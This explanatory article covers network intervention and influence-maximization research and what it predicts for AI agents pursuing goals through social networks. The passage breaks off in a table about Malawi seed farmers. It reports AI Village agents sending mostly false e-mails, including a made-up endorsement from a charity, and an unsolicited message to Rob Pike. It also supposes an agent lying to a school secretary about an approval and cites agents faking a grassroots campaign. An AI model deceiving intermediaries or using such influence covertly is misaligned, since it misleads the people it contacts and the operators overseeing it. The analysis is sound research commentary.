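# What network intervention research predicts about AI agents that pursue outcomes through social networks

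## What is a network intervention, and how could an AI agent carry one out?

A network intervention is a deliberate attempt to change behaviour by using or altering the ties between people. For example, a health department that wants fewer teenagers to smoke can train the few pupils whom others look up to and rely on them to talk to their peers, instead of lecturing every pupil in a school. Valente (2012), in *Network Interventions*, counted at least 20 published studies that recruited leaders nominated by members of their group. Most were randomised trials that tried to get evidence-based practices into medicine. Companies use the same principle when they prompt customers to tell friends about a purchase.

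In 1955 Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld set out the "two-step flow". *The Influence "Paradox"* (Hsiao and Christakis, 2026) summarises it as the claim that mass media move public opinion indirectly, through "opinion leaders" who take in the news and pass it on to others. Katz's 1957 review, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication*, concluded that several follow-up studies had largely corroborated the hypothesis and considerably refined it.

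An AI agent is an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that takes actions over many steps to reach a goal. Such an agent could now take the health department's role by choosing the people, writing to them, and waiting for the effect to spread.

### A town of 1,000 people

Take an invented town of 1,000 people, 600 of whom have had a certain vaccine. The mayor's office asks an AI agent to get the number to 800. This is a population-level goal, meaning an objective scored on a whole group. If $y_i$ is 1 when person $i$ has had the vaccine and 0 otherwise, the agent's score is

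$$Y = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} y_i$$

and its task is to move $Y$ from 0.6 to 0.8. The formula has no term for who persuaded whom, what they said, or what else changed in the town along the way.

On a map of the town's social network, each person is a node and each relationship is a tie. Which relationships count as ties depends on what the mapmaker asks. *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) describes a trial of health education in 176 Honduran villages. Airoldi and Christakis asked people who they spent free time with, who they discussed personal or private matters with, and who their close friends were. They drew a tie between two people if either named the other. A person's degree is the number of ties they have. The Honduran households had 7.7 close connections on average, with a range of 0 to 43.

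Suppose the agent writes to 40 unvaccinated people. These are its seeds, the people it reaches first and from whom the effect is meant to spread. One of them, a hairdresser with a degree of 60, gets the vaccine and mentions it at work. Two clients then book vaccine appointments, and one of them persuades her brother to do the same. This chain of adoptions is a cascade. An intermediary is anyone through whom influence passes on its way to the outcome, such as the hairdresser. A school secretary who decides whether the agent's notice goes out on the parents' mailing list is also an intermediary, even though the secretary was vaccinated years ago and so can't become a new adopter.

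Where a cascade starts can matter a great deal. Airoldi and Christakis illustrate this with a drawing of a village of 58 people, in which two randomly chosen seeds influence 4 others. When a random friend of each takes their place, the new pair influences 14. (The drawing explains the idea; it does not report a result. Choosing the best seeds is a computational problem with its own literature.)

A spillover is the effect that treating some people has on the outcomes of people who weren't treated, and it is easy to overcount. Suppose 25 of the 40 seeds get the vaccine, and over the next three months so do 60 of the 360 unvaccinated people whom the agent never contacted, bringing the town's total to 685 vaccinated people. If 35 of those 60 would have gone anyway after a reminder from their doctor, the spillover is only the other 25. The agent can't work out that number from its own records,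 because they don't show what would have happened in the town without the agent. Statisticians use the term interference when one person's outcome depends on the treatment of others. Spillovers can also be negative. For example, a dozen people who were about to get the vaccine might put it off after hearing that an AI agent has been trying to influence their hairdresser.

### Valente's four strategies

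Valente sorts network interventions into four strategies, in order of increasing complexity.

The simplest is to choose individuals by their place in the network. Most programmes of this kind look for opinion leaders, usually by asking members of the group for nominations and taking the top 10 to 15 per cent, which would be 100 to 150 people in the town. But leaders have a stake in the way things are, so for a controversial behaviour Valente suggests "bridges", people who link groups that otherwise have little contact, such as a nurse who lives among the farming families and works in the town centre. A campaign that needs early momentum can look for people with a low adoption threshold, which is the number or share of a person's contacts who must adopt before that person does. Someone who gets the vaccine once two of five friends have had it has a threshold of 40 per cent. A programme may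 also seek out people on the margins, such as a widower with no close ties, whether or not they can persuade others, because news reaches them late and they may miss out on services.

The best-connected people are not always the right ones to recruit. Hsiao and Christakis describe the field evidence on targeting them as inconsistent. Valente cites a study of public health officials in the 1960s in which opinion leaders adopted measles immunisation programmes early, which suited their profession's outlook, but adopted diabetes screening late, which looked riskier. If the town's vaccine is contentious, an agent that starts with prominent citizens may be recruiting the people who will be slowest to accept it.

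The next strategy, segmentation, targets groups of people who change together. An algorithm might divide the town into clusters that turn out to be the mill workers, two church congregations and the parents of small children. The agent could then ask the mill to hold a vaccination morning for an entire shift, so that nobody has to go first. Segmentation suits behaviours that become more valuable as more people adopt them. Valente also recommends it for lowering resistance to controversial changes.

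Induction stimulates interaction between people to set off a cascade. In a word-of-mouth campaign, the agent would give each newly vaccinated person something to forward. In a more structured version, seeds recruit their contacts, who recruit theirs, and coupons are used to track who recruited whom. If the agent sent three coupons to each of its 40 seeds, and everyone recruited three new people, the first wave would be 120 people, the second 360, and the third 1,080, which is more than the whole town. Real recruitment is much less even. Valente mentions one participant in such a scheme who generated more than 100 recruits.

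Alteration changes the network itself. The agent could add people, by sending trained volunteers door to door, or add ties, by introducing a hesitant mother to one whose children have had the vaccine. It could also rewire the network by pairing people up in a buddy system. Alteration includes deletion too, which counter-terrorism agencies use to break up organisations and health agencies use to slow disease. Health agencies often do this by getting a well-placed person to take precautions, which stops transmission without removing anyone. In the town, an agent might report the vaccine's loudest opponent to the moderators of a local online group until they expel him. If ten people got the vaccine as a result, $Y$ would rise by 0.01, the same as if ten people had got it after meeting a reassuring neighbour.

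The choice also depends on how common the behaviour already is. Below 15 per cent, Valente would use network data to check whether the early adopters are leaders or people on the fringe whom others will be slow to copy. Above 75 per cent, he would use the data to find the people who have not yet adopted the behaviour. The town starts at 60 per cent with a target of 80, so an agent that followed this advice would switch from looking for persuaders to looking for holdouts at 75 per cent.

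### What agents can do now

Valente noted in 2012 that e-mail, texting and social media let researchers measure networks unobtrusively and run interventions at scale. Software can now take these steps by itself. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, browse the web, send e-mails and make purchases through accounts the user connects. OpenAI opened them in December 2026 to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). At launch, each Dot ran on a separate computer in the cloud with its own browser, and plugins linked it to over 4,000 apps (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). More than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, Meta's rival agent, after a month and a half (CNA, 2026, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*).

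Valente's strategies map easily onto these tools, though this is an inference and no one has reported a Dot carrying them out. With access to the mayor's office mailbox, an agent could work out who writes to whom; Valente lists archived phone, e-mail and text traffic among the sources of network data. The agent could also draft a different message for each congregation, introduce two residents to each other, and order the coupons. Each of these steps is an ordinary use of e-mail, a browser or a payment card.

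Keverenge reports that a Dot's proactive background research uses read-only tools, and that users can set rules that require approval for particular actions or block them. The people those actions affect, such as the hairdresser and the school secretary, can't set these rules.

Institutions already use AI to pursue goals roughly like this one. KFF Health News' *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* covers its use in California's branch of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A state spokesperson said health plans have flexibility in how they handle renewals, including with AI tools. The economist Mark Duggan described a long-standing fear that insurers could use such software to cherry-pick patients. An enrolment total, like $Y$, does not show how it was raised.

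### Three effects beyond the goal

Unintended diffusion is the spread of a message or behaviour to people nobody meant to reach, or in a form nobody intended. Suppose the agent truthfully tells its seeds that the clinic has 200 doses this month. After three retellings, people are saying that the vaccine is about to run out, and families from the next town are queuing at the clinic.

Spillovers are effects on outcomes, regardless of which message spread. The 25 extra vaccinations among people the agent never contacted are a welcome spillover. Producing spillovers is usually the point of a network intervention, so a spillover is not in itself a sign of trouble. The worrying effects are those on outcomes the agent's goal doesn't cover, such as a falling-out between the two congregations over the campaign.

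Manipulation is covert or deceptive influence that its target would object to if they understood it. Suppose the agent tells the school secretary that the head teacher has approved the notice, when nobody has asked the head teacher. The secretary sends it to 300 parents. Every parent receives accurate information about the vaccine from someone they trust. The agent has deceived only the intermediary, so checking the accuracy of what the parents read would not reveal the deception.

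### Bad operators and bad means

Valente cautions that network interventions "are not agnostic or impartial" but depend on the goals behind them. The same map of a network can help to spread a behaviour or to stop it. A malicious operator could direct agents to fill the town's online groups with invented stories of injury. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a case in which a small cluster of agents fakes a grassroots movement around a ballot measure with no human in the loop.

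The mayor's office has no such aim. If its agent deceives the secretary, the harm comes from the means, which nobody asked for. Something similar happened on a small scale in AI Village, a project that gives AI agents their own computers, internet access and open-ended goals. According to *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (Tekofsky, 2025), the organisers told the agents to "reduce global poverty as much as you can". One agent built a tool to check whether people qualify for benefits, and several began promoting it to charities, which would have been the intermediaries. Only one charity, Heifer International, replied, and it declined. One agent described the exchange to the others as "social proof", and in later e-mails agents told other charities that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it globally.

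While pursuing that goal and a second one, creating a popular puzzle game, the agents built on Anthropic's Claude models tried to send about 300 e-mails in two weeks. Most contained false statements. Tekofsky found no stated intent to lie in the agents' written reasoning, and leaves open whether "lying" is the right word. Only a few dozen e-mails reached a person, because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

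That last protection soon failed. On Christmas Day 2025 the goal was to "do random acts of kindness", and an agent running on a newer Claude model e-mailed its thanks to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) uses the project's logs to trace how the agent found a working address in the public record of a code change. Pike was furious. The e-mail stated openly that it came from an AI system, so deception was not the problem. Willison objected to letting agents send unsolicited e-mail to real people without human review. The organisers then told the agents to stop. Willison came to accept that an instruction of this kind was necessary, because an agent with free use of a computer could otherwise open a webmail account elsewhere.

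Nobody measured whether anything spread onwards from these e-mails, so they are evidence about how agents treat the people they contact, but not about cascades. They do show why an operator's good intentions are not a reason to exclude a case. How a false endorsement spreads through a network does not depend on whether the operator was a propagandist or a charity, so the predictions of network research apply to both.

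### From human-run trials to agents

Humans designed the field trials behind those predictions, so applying the results to an AI agent is extrapolation. In Honduras, researchers published their protocol in advance and fixed the rule for selecting households. Trained community health workers visited those households every month for 22 months, and separate teams collected the data.

Extrapolating from health workers to agents could overestimate or underestimate the agents' effect. An agent can write to all 400 unvaccinated residents in an afternoon and revise its approach after each reply, which no health worker can do, but a health worker talks with families in their homes. Valente raised the same doubt about electronic interventions in general, asking whether their greater reach makes up for weaker persuasion. Answering that for agents requires experiments on agents. An agent scored on $Y$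 also composes its own messages unless someone restricts it, whereas the Honduran health workers taught from 15 set modules.

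## How does an optimizer choose whom to reach first?

The agent in the invented town wrote to 40 of the 400 unvaccinated residents. There are more than $10^{55}$ ways to choose 40 people from 400, too many for any computer to compare. In 2001 the computer scientists Pedro Domingos and Matthew Richardson posed the same problem for marketing. A company has data on how strongly its customers influence one another, can give free samples to only a few of them, and wants to choose the few who would set off the largest cascade of purchases. Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos (2003), in *Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form, called influence maximization. The task is to choose a fixed number of people to reach first, called seeds, so that the expected cascade is as large as possible.

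### The independent cascade model

Comparing seeds requires a rule for how behaviour spreads. One of the most widely used is the independent cascade model. The seeds start as adopters. Each new adopter gets one chance, in the next round, to persuade each contact who hasn't adopted yet. Person $v$'s attempt to persuade person $w$ succeeds with probability $p_{vw}$, whatever has happened before. Adopters never drop the behaviour, and the cascade ends when a round brings no new adopters.

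The expected spread of a seed set $S$, written $\sigma(S)$, is the average number of adopters at the end, counting the seeds themselves. With $k$ seeds to place, the problem is

$$\max_{|S|=k}\ \sigma(S)$$

In a network of nine people, A can influence B, C, D and E; F can influence C, D and E; and G can influence H and I. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. Seeding A alone reaches A plus, on average, half of the other four people, so $\sigma(\{A\}) = 1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 3$. Seeding F alone yields 2.5, and seeding G alone yields 2.

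An agent with two seeds does better to pick A and G than A and F, the two best-connected people. C, D and E each already have a 0.5 chance of adopting because of A, so F's attempt on each of them makes a difference only in the other half of cases and adds $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ per person. F therefore adds $1 + 3 \times 0.25 = 1.75$ to A's total, while G, whose contacts A can't reach, adds the full 2.

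| Seeds | Expected adopters |
|---|---|
| A and F | 4.75 |
| A and G | 5 |
| F and G | 4.5 |

### Why greedy choice works

Greedy choice finds A and G here. It picks the person who raises $\sigma$ the most, then the person who adds the most to that, and so on until all the seeds are chosen. It doesn't always find the best set. Suppose there are two seeds, every attempt succeeds, X can influence persons 1 to 4, Y can influence 1, 2 and 5, and Z can influence 3, 4 and 6. Greedy choice takes X first and ends with 7 adopters, whereas Y and Z together yield 8.

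Finding the best set of seeds is NP-hard, which Kempe and colleagues show using the Set Cover problem. Suppose a town has 30 clubs and $n$ residents, and the mayor wants to know whether some 5 clubs include every resident between them. The matching network has a node for each club and each resident, and each club has a tie to each of its members that always transmits. Five seeds can reach $n + 5$ nodes exactly when five such clubs exist. A fast way to find the best seeds in every network would therefore also be a fast way to solve every Set Cover problem, and nobody has found one.

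Greedy choice still comes with a guarantee, because expected spread is submodular, meaning that it has diminishing returns. If $S$ is a smaller set of seeds inside a larger set $T$, then for any further person $v$

$$\sigma(S \cup \{v\}) - \sigma(S) \ \ge\ \sigma(T \cup \{v\}) - \sigma(T)$$

F, for example, adds 2.5 to an empty set but only 1.75 once A is in it.

Kempe and colleagues prove the inequality by tossing a coin for every tie before the cascade begins, keeping the ties where the attempt would succeed, and erasing the rest. It makes no difference whether chance settles an attempt then or when $v$ adopts. A person then adopts exactly when a path of surviving ties leads to them from a seed. On any one such map, adding $v$ to $S$ brings in the people whom $v$ can reach and $S$ can't. The larger set $T$ reaches everyone $S$ reaches and perhaps more, so adding $v$ to $T$ brings in no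 more people than adding $v$ to $S$. The inequality holds on every map, so it also holds for $\sigma$, which is the average over the maps.

The 63 per cent follows in a few lines, from an older theorem by George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher. Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the spread of the best $k$ seeds and $S_i$ the first $i$ greedy picks. Adding all $k$ of the best seeds to $S_i$ would bring the total to at least $\mathrm{OPT}$. Because returns diminish, their separate contributions to $S_i$ sum to at least the remaining gap, so at least one of them would close $1/k$ of it. The next greedy pick does no worse than that one. Each step therefore leaves at most a fraction $1 - 1/k$ of the gap, and after $k$ steps

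$$\sigma(S_k)\ \ge\ \left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)^{k}\right)\mathrm{OPT}\ \ge\ \left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)\mathrm{OPT}\ \approx\ 0.63\ \mathrm{OPT}$$

In practice, nobody can calculate $\sigma$ exactly in a large network, so Kempe and colleagues estimated it by simulating each cascade 10,000 times. Using an estimate lowers the guarantee, but more simulations can make the reduction arbitrarily small.

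### When hubs get in each other's way

The same overlap that made F a poor partner for A occurs in real networks. Kempe and colleagues tested several ways of choosing seeds on a network of 10,748 physicists linked by joint papers. When each joint paper gave a 10 per cent chance of transmission, one well-chosen seed set off a cascade through almost a quarter of the network. Adding the next most connected physicists extended the reach very little, because the first cascade had usually reached them already. Beyond 12 seeds, people picked at random did better than the most connected. Greedy selection kept extending the reach because it favoured people whom the first cascade had missed. Hsiao and Christakis likewise warn that favouring people with many ties may fail when those people cluster together.

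The best seed also depends on how easily the behaviour spreads. *Phase Transition in the Maximal Influence Problem* (Kolumbus and Solomon, 2017) describes a network of 13 people in which two hubs have six contacts each and one person knows only the two hubs. The best single seed is a hub if attempts to pass on the behaviour succeed less than 80 per cent of the time, and the person with two contacts if they succeed more often. *Diffusion in Random Networks* (Manshadi, Misra and Rodilitz, 2018) finds that seeding people with few ties minimises the cost in a model where people contact each other repeatedly until everyone has adopted.

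Starting with the hub is still a common default. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), a simulation of persuasion among AI agents, makes the most-followed member of each network the persuader.

### How much is targeting worth?

In *Just a Few Seeds More*, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025) measure the value of choosing seeds well by how many extra random seeds would be needed to reach as many people. They prove that, in the independent cascade model on a broad range of random networks, either seeding a few more people at random produces a larger cascade than seeding the best people, or even the best people produce only a limited cascade.

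In the simplest networks, where every pair of people is equally likely to have a tie, let $d$ be the average number of ties per person and $c$ the chance that an informed person passes the message to a given contact. If $cd > 1$, each person who hears the message tells more than one other on average, and random seeding catches up with targeting. If $cd \le 1$, the share of people reached shrinks towards zero as the network grows, however good the seeds. These conditions come from a working-paper version, Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2018), and assume that the seeds are few compared with the population. The comparison favors targeting, because it sets random seeding against an imaginary "omniscient" planner who knows beforehand exactly who will tell whom.

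Tossing the coins in advance shows why so few extra seeds are enough. When $cd > 1$, the surviving ties join a large share of the population into one giant cluster and leave everyone else in tiny ones. A single seed anywhere in the giant cluster informs all of it. At $cd = 1.5$ the giant cluster holds about 58 per cent of people, so the chance that seven random seeds all miss it is about 1 in 450. The omniscient planner is sure to hit the giant cluster, but the remaining seeds can add only tiny ones. In simulations with 1,000 people, seven random seeds came within 5 per cent of the reach of five seeds chosen by the planner at $cd = 1.5$, and 23 random seeds came within 5 per cent of 20 chosen ones at $cd = 2$.

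Targeting may add little even where a few people have enormous numbers of ties, because so many people know these hubs that a handful of random seeds will probably reach them. Suppose a hub has ties to thousands of people who know nobody else, and each attempt to pass on information succeeds half the time. Seeding the hub informs about half of them. A random seed is almost certainly one of the others, but that person has an even chance of telling the hub. With six random seeds, the hub stays uninformed only once in 64 times, so on average they reach about 98 per cent as many people as seeding the hub would.

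Akbarpour and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated cascades on maps of real networks. In a Facebook network of nearly 4,000 people with a 5 per cent chance of transmission, 10 random seeds beat 11 seeds chosen for their "diffusion centrality", a score for how far a message starting with a given person would travel. On Indian village networks, using a more complicated model of how news of microfinance spreads, 11 random seeds reached 169 households, compared with 175 for the 10 most central seeds. The researchers cite an estimate that surveying the networks of 120 Indian villages would cost about \$190,000 and take more than eight months. In Stanford GSB's *Are Influencers Overrated?*, Akbarpour says a campaigner might do better "just ignoring the network altogether and seeding a few more people".

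Targeting matters more in some situations. In the village simulations, when the message had only one or two rounds to spread, random seeding needed between 3 and 13 extra seeds to match targeted seeding. Scattered seeds also do badly when people need to hear from several others before they act. Targeting can also be essential for stopping a spread. Vaccinating the hub in the example above would end an outbreak, whereas random vaccination would have to cover most of the population to have a good chance of including the hub.

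### Near the critical point

Choosing well matters most close to $cd = 1$, the boundary between the two cases. Kolumbus and Solomon compared greedy and random seed choice across the full range of contagion probabilities. Below the critical probability, every cascade is small, so choosing carefully gains little. Above it, almost any seed lands in or near the giant cluster. Near the critical point, cluster sizes vary widely, so the size of the cascade depends heavily on which clusters the seeds fall into.

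On the largest part of a collaboration network of physicists, greedy choice beat random choice by more than 1 per cent of the network in only 11 per cent of the range of probabilities. That share shrinks as networks grow. For random networks averaging three ties per person, Kolumbus and Solomon's fitted curve implies that greedy choice gains at least 1 per cent over about 17 per cent of the range with 1,000 people, but only about 7 per cent with 10,000. So choosing seeds carefully is more likely to be worth the effort in a small town than in a country. An agent that doesn't know how contagious its message is can't tell in advance whether careful choice would be worth it.

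### A little advertising

In all of these models people learn about the behaviour only from their contacts. Rossman and Fisher (2021), in *Network hubs cease to be influential in the presence of low levels*, of advertising, relaxed that assumption. In their simulations, the chance that a person who hasn't yet adopted does so in the next time step is

$$\alpha + \beta \times (\text{share of the person's contacts who have adopted})$$

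where $\alpha$ is the strength of outside influence, such as advertising, and $\beta$ is the strength of word of mouth. They started each simulation from either the most central person or a random one and timed how long it took for half the network to adopt.

With no advertising, starting from the hub of an artificial 1,000-person network was more than twice as fast. The researchers then raised the advertising strength, $\alpha$, in small steps, measured as a percentage of the level that saturates the network within 100 time steps in half of all runs. The hub's advantage dropped sharply at the first step, 0.26 per cent, and had almost vanished above 3 per cent. The advantage collapsed in the same way on real Twitter and e-mail networks, including that of the energy company Enron. Even weak advertising creates new adopters all over the network, and each acts as another seed.

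Two things limit this result. It concerns how fast a behaviour spreads, so it doesn't show that hubs make no difference to how far a behaviour spreads before it dies out. And most of the simulations used a single seed. With several seeds, Rossman and Fisher found that choosing them carefully gave a far smaller advantage to begin with, though advertising wore it away less quickly. (Fisher took a job at Facebook, which sells advertising, after the research was essentially complete.)

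### Learning the network from a few cascades

*Seeding with Costly Network Information* (Eckles, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2019) shows that a planner can often choose whom to reach first without mapping the network. Targeting looks expensive partly because mapping is expensive. Instead, the planner gives traceable coupons to one random person, who can pass them on, and records everyone who uses one. This "spread query" reveals who adopted but not who persuaded whom.

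After enough queries, some people turn up in many recorded cascades. In the model, influence is equally strong in both directions, so a person who often ends up in cascades started by others also tends to start large ones. The method seeds the person who appears most often, ignores the cascades that include that person, and repeats. The number of queries it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of seeds and hardly at all with population size. On a Facebook network of 41,536 people at the University of Pennsylvania, about 200 queries were enough to match greedy selection using the complete network map.

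The method has nearly the 63 per cent guarantee, minus a small share of the whole population, which matters when cascades are tiny. For example, random queries will probably never find a small, tight-knit group among thousands of people with no ties. Eckles and colleagues point out that Akbarpour's theorems describe average behaviour in random networks with large cascades, whereas their own guarantee covers any network. The two groups agree that information about the network is worth less when there are more seeds.

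Cruder information may also be enough. Sadler (2025), in *Seeding a Simple Contagion*, proposes sorting people into broad categories, estimating how many new adopters an average seed in each category generates, and seeding the category with the highest estimate. An agent using this method in the town might choose mill workers without knowing who any individual mill worker's friends are.

### What this predicts for an agent

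None of these models was built around an AI agent's costs, so it is an inference that an agent whose messages cost almost nothing would gain more from contacting many people than from finding the best few.

An invented example shows how much more an agent can gain by writing to everyone than by choosing recipients well. Suppose one message in ten persuades its recipient, and each person persuaded brings in 0.5 others on average, or 1.5 if the agent picks the best 40 recipients. Writing to those 40 yields 4 adopters directly and 6 through their contacts, for a total of 10. Writing to all 400 unvaccinated residents yields 40 directly and 20 through contacts, for a total of 60 if their contacts don't overlap. To match that, each person persuaded among the best 40 would have to bring in 14 others.

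AI agents also make targeting easier, because they can read network data from a mailbox and use every message with a trackable link as a small spread query. That weakens the argument from the cost of surveys, but it doesn't overturn the prediction, because the omniscient planner in Akbarpour's comparison already has a perfect map of the network at no cost. When messages spread well, having that map helps only as much as adding a few seeds, which an agent can do by sending a few more e-mails. An agent that writes to everyone is also advertising, which Rossman and Fisher's results suggest would erode any advantage of starting with a hub.

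The prediction would fail if contacts became scarce again. If the mayor's office had to approve each message, or spam filters blocked bulk mail, the agent might get only 40 seeds, and choosing them well could be worth the effort. An agent with the opposite task, such as stopping a rumour about the vaccine, would also have more reason to single out the few people through whom most of the rumour passes.

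### What the objective leaves out

The standard objective, $\sigma$, counts adopters. Kempe and colleagues allow some people to count for more than others, such as a teacher whose students all buy the textbook she chooses, but the weights can't be negative, so nothing that happens to an intermediary can lower $\sigma$. If the hairdresser persuades two clients and loses three others who resent being lectured, $\sigma$ still rises by two.

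Abebe, Adamic and Kleinberg (2017), in *Mitigating Overexposure in Viral Marketing*, do subtract something. They cite evidence that businesses offering coupons through the discount site Groupon get lower ratings on Yelp, perhaps because the coupons attract customers who were never likely to enjoy the product. In their model, people who like a product pass it on and people who dislike it don't. The firm's payoff is

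$$\pi(S) = p\,|V^{+}(S)| - q\,|V^{-}(S)|$$

where $V^{+}(S)$ is the set of people who see the product and accept it, $V^{-}(S)$ is the set who see it and reject it, and $p$ and $q$ are the gain and loss from each.

This change removes the diminishing returns. Let $p = q = 1$, and suppose seeding the hairdresser wins over her and a friend but annoys three clients, for a payoff of $2 - 3 = -1$. Seeding the barber wins over him and his brother but annoys the same three people, again for $-1$. Seeding both wins over four people and still annoys only three, for $4 - 3 = 1$. A greedy algorithm would seed no one, because every first pick has a negative payoff. Abebe and colleagues give a different algorithm, which finds the best set quickly as long as there is no limit on the number of seeds. But $q$ measures damage to the firm's reputation, so misleading a client who never complains doesn't lower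 the payoff.

Research on fairness examines who benefits from a cascade. *Group-Fairness in Influence Maximization* (2019) reports that standard methods often neglect small groups, since a large group offers more adopters per seed. Du, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Procedural and Outcome Fairness in Seed Allocation for Influence Maximization*, show that giving each group the same share of seeds doesn't solve this. For example, one group might consist of three mutual friends and another of two friends and a loner. If each seed brings one unit of benefit to itself and each of its contacts, one seed per group gives the first group an average of 1 unit per person and the second at most two thirds. This model still can't represent a person who would have been better off if the agent had never written to anyone, because becoming a seed always raises a person's score and having a seed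 as a contact never lowers it.

A designer could subtract a penalty for harm to intermediaries, but would need some way to measure that harm. The usual 63 per cent guarantee might also no longer hold, because it requires that adding a seed never lowers the score. Abebe and colleagues note that without a penalty or a limit on seeds, the best strategy under the standard objective is to contact everyone. If one message in fifty misleads somebody, an agent that writes to 40 people will mislead about one of them, and writing to 400 will mislead about eight.

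## What changes when people need to hear from several others?

In the independent cascade model, each client who mentions the vaccine to the hairdresser has a separate chance of persuading her, and one can be enough. But if the vaccine is contentious, she might book an appointment only after a second client recommends it. If most of the town decides this way, scattering seeds widely can fail completely.

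### Thresholds and complex contagion

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Thomas Schelling modelled collective behaviour as a chain reaction among people with different adoption thresholds. *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (Centola and Macy, 2007) divides such chain reactions into simple contagions, which a person can catch from one adopter, as with a cold or a football score, and complex contagions, which require contact with at least two.

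In a complex contagion, the number of different sources matters, not the number of exposures. If each conversation about the vaccine has a 10 per cent chance of persuading someone in a simple contagion, ten conversations with the same neighbour succeed with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65 per cent. In a complex contagion, those ten conversations would not be enough, because the neighbour counts as only one source.

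Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need to hear from several others before adopting a behaviour. Some behaviours, such as joining a strike, are more worthwhile when others take part. Some lack credibility at first, as when doctors were reluctant to adopt medical innovations until they saw colleagues using them. Relying on several sources for credibility is reasonable, because a surprising story is less likely to be made up if several people tell it. Other behaviours lack legitimacy, so the first people to wear a strange fashion risk being shunned. Finally, excitement can build in a crowd.

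For well-connected people, it matters whether the threshold is a fixed number of contacts or a share of them. Jackson and Storms (2017), in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, describe someone who wants to learn bridge once three friends play, however many friends they have. Under a share threshold of 15 per cent, a person with 7 contacts needs two adopters, while the hairdresser, with 60, needs nine. Jackson and Storms found that share thresholds explained smoking in one American high school better than number thresholds did.

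### When the second seed adds more than the first

Thresholds don't always break the greedy algorithm. Kempe and colleagues also proved the 63 per cent guarantee for the linear threshold model, in which person $w$ gives each contact $v$ a weight $b_{vw}$. The weights add up to at most 1. Person $w$ adopts once

$$\sum_{v \in A} b_{vw} \ge \theta_w$$

where $A$ is the set of $w$'s contacts who have adopted and $\theta_w$ is $w$'s threshold. The model draws each threshold at random between 0 and 1, after the planner has chosen the seeds.

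Suppose the barber has two contacts, each with a weight of 0.5. He adopts with probability 0.5 if one of them adopts and with certainty if both do, so each contact adds 0.5 to the probability. If his threshold is instead fixed at two contacts, the first adds nothing and the second adds 1, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

With random thresholds, the proof for independent cascades needs only a small change. Each person $w$ picks at most one contact in advance, choosing $v$ with probability $b_{vw}$. A person adopts exactly when a chain of picks leads back to a seed, which gives the same probabilities as the random-threshold model. As before, the number of people reachable from the seeds has diminishing returns as seeds are added.

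*The Diffusion of Networking Technologies* (2012) contrasts this with the case where thresholds are fixed and the planner knows them. In that case, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, no fast algorithm can guarantee a result close to the best one in every network. Knowing people's thresholds can therefore make the worst case harder, because the guarantee for random thresholds covers only the average over people's possible thresholds.

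When people adopt only after two of their contacts have, seeds placed far apart can fail to spread adoption. Suppose twelve people stand in a ring, numbered like a clock, and each is tied to the two nearest people on either side. If the seeds are 12 and 1, persons 11 and 2 adopt in the first round because each knows both seeds. Persons 10 and 3 follow, then 9 and 4, and the whole ring has adopted after five rounds. If the seeds are 12 and 6 instead, no one else adopts because no one knows both.

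In a simple contagion on the same ring, either pair would reach everyone, but the opposite pair would take two rounds instead of three. Placing seeds far apart speeds up simple contagion but can stop complex contagion from spreading.

The greedy algorithm can fail to choose anyone in the ring when the network also contains two separate pairs of friends, in which each person copies the other immediately. The first seed produces two adopters in a pair but only one in the ring. The algorithm therefore picks one person from each pair and ends with four adopters, although two adjacent seeds in the ring would have produced twelve. It would still end with four if the ring had 1,000 people.

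Schoenebeck, Tao and Yu (2020), in *Think Globally, Act Locally*, prove a general version of the ring result. They study very large random networks made of nested communities, where everyone adopts after a fixed number of contacts, at least two, have done so. Unless ties between communities are exceptionally rare, the best plan puts every seed in a single community. When the threshold is two, the community to choose is the one with the highest value of

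$$\text{chance that two members have a tie} \times \sqrt{\text{number of members}}$$

so a large, loosely knit mill can be a better choice than a small, close-knit congregation. Random seeding also loses its appeal. Jackson and Storms find that when people have thresholds, seeding according to the network's communities significantly outperforms it.

Choosing seeds with traceable coupons may also work less well, because that method relies on influence being equally strong in both directions. In *Emergent Directedness in Social Contagion*, Tschofenig and Guilbeault (2025) simulated the paths contagions take and found that those of complex contagions often work in only one direction. For example, two friends in the choir may win over an outsider who knows them both, while the outsider alone can't win over either friend. An agent relying on coupons might therefore seed people who are easy to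 reach but don't start a contagion.

### Two farmers per village

*Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) tested the theory in 200 villages in Malawi. The technology was pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. It raised yields by 44 per cent for the trained farmers who used it, but only 9 of 4,004 farmers had practised it the year before. The Ministry of Agriculture's field staff trained two farmers, called seed farmers, in each village. The researchers randomly assigned 50 villages to each of four ways of choosing the seed farmers.

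In the benchmark villages, field staff chose as they normally would. In the "complex" villages, the researchers mapped the network and picked the pair of farmers who would spread the technique furthest if people needed about two informed contacts. Both farmers were usually central, and 18 per cent of households had ties to both. In the "simple" villages, the researchers assumed that one informed contact was enough, which usually gave one central farmer and one on the edge. In the "geographic" villages, they used the complex rule but guessed ties from how close together people lived. The farmers chosen this way were neighbours who were poorer and less central.

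| How the seeds were chosen | Villages with any new adopter, year 2 | Year 3 | Share of farmers adopting, year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field staff (benchmark) | 42% | 54% | 3.8% | 7.5% |
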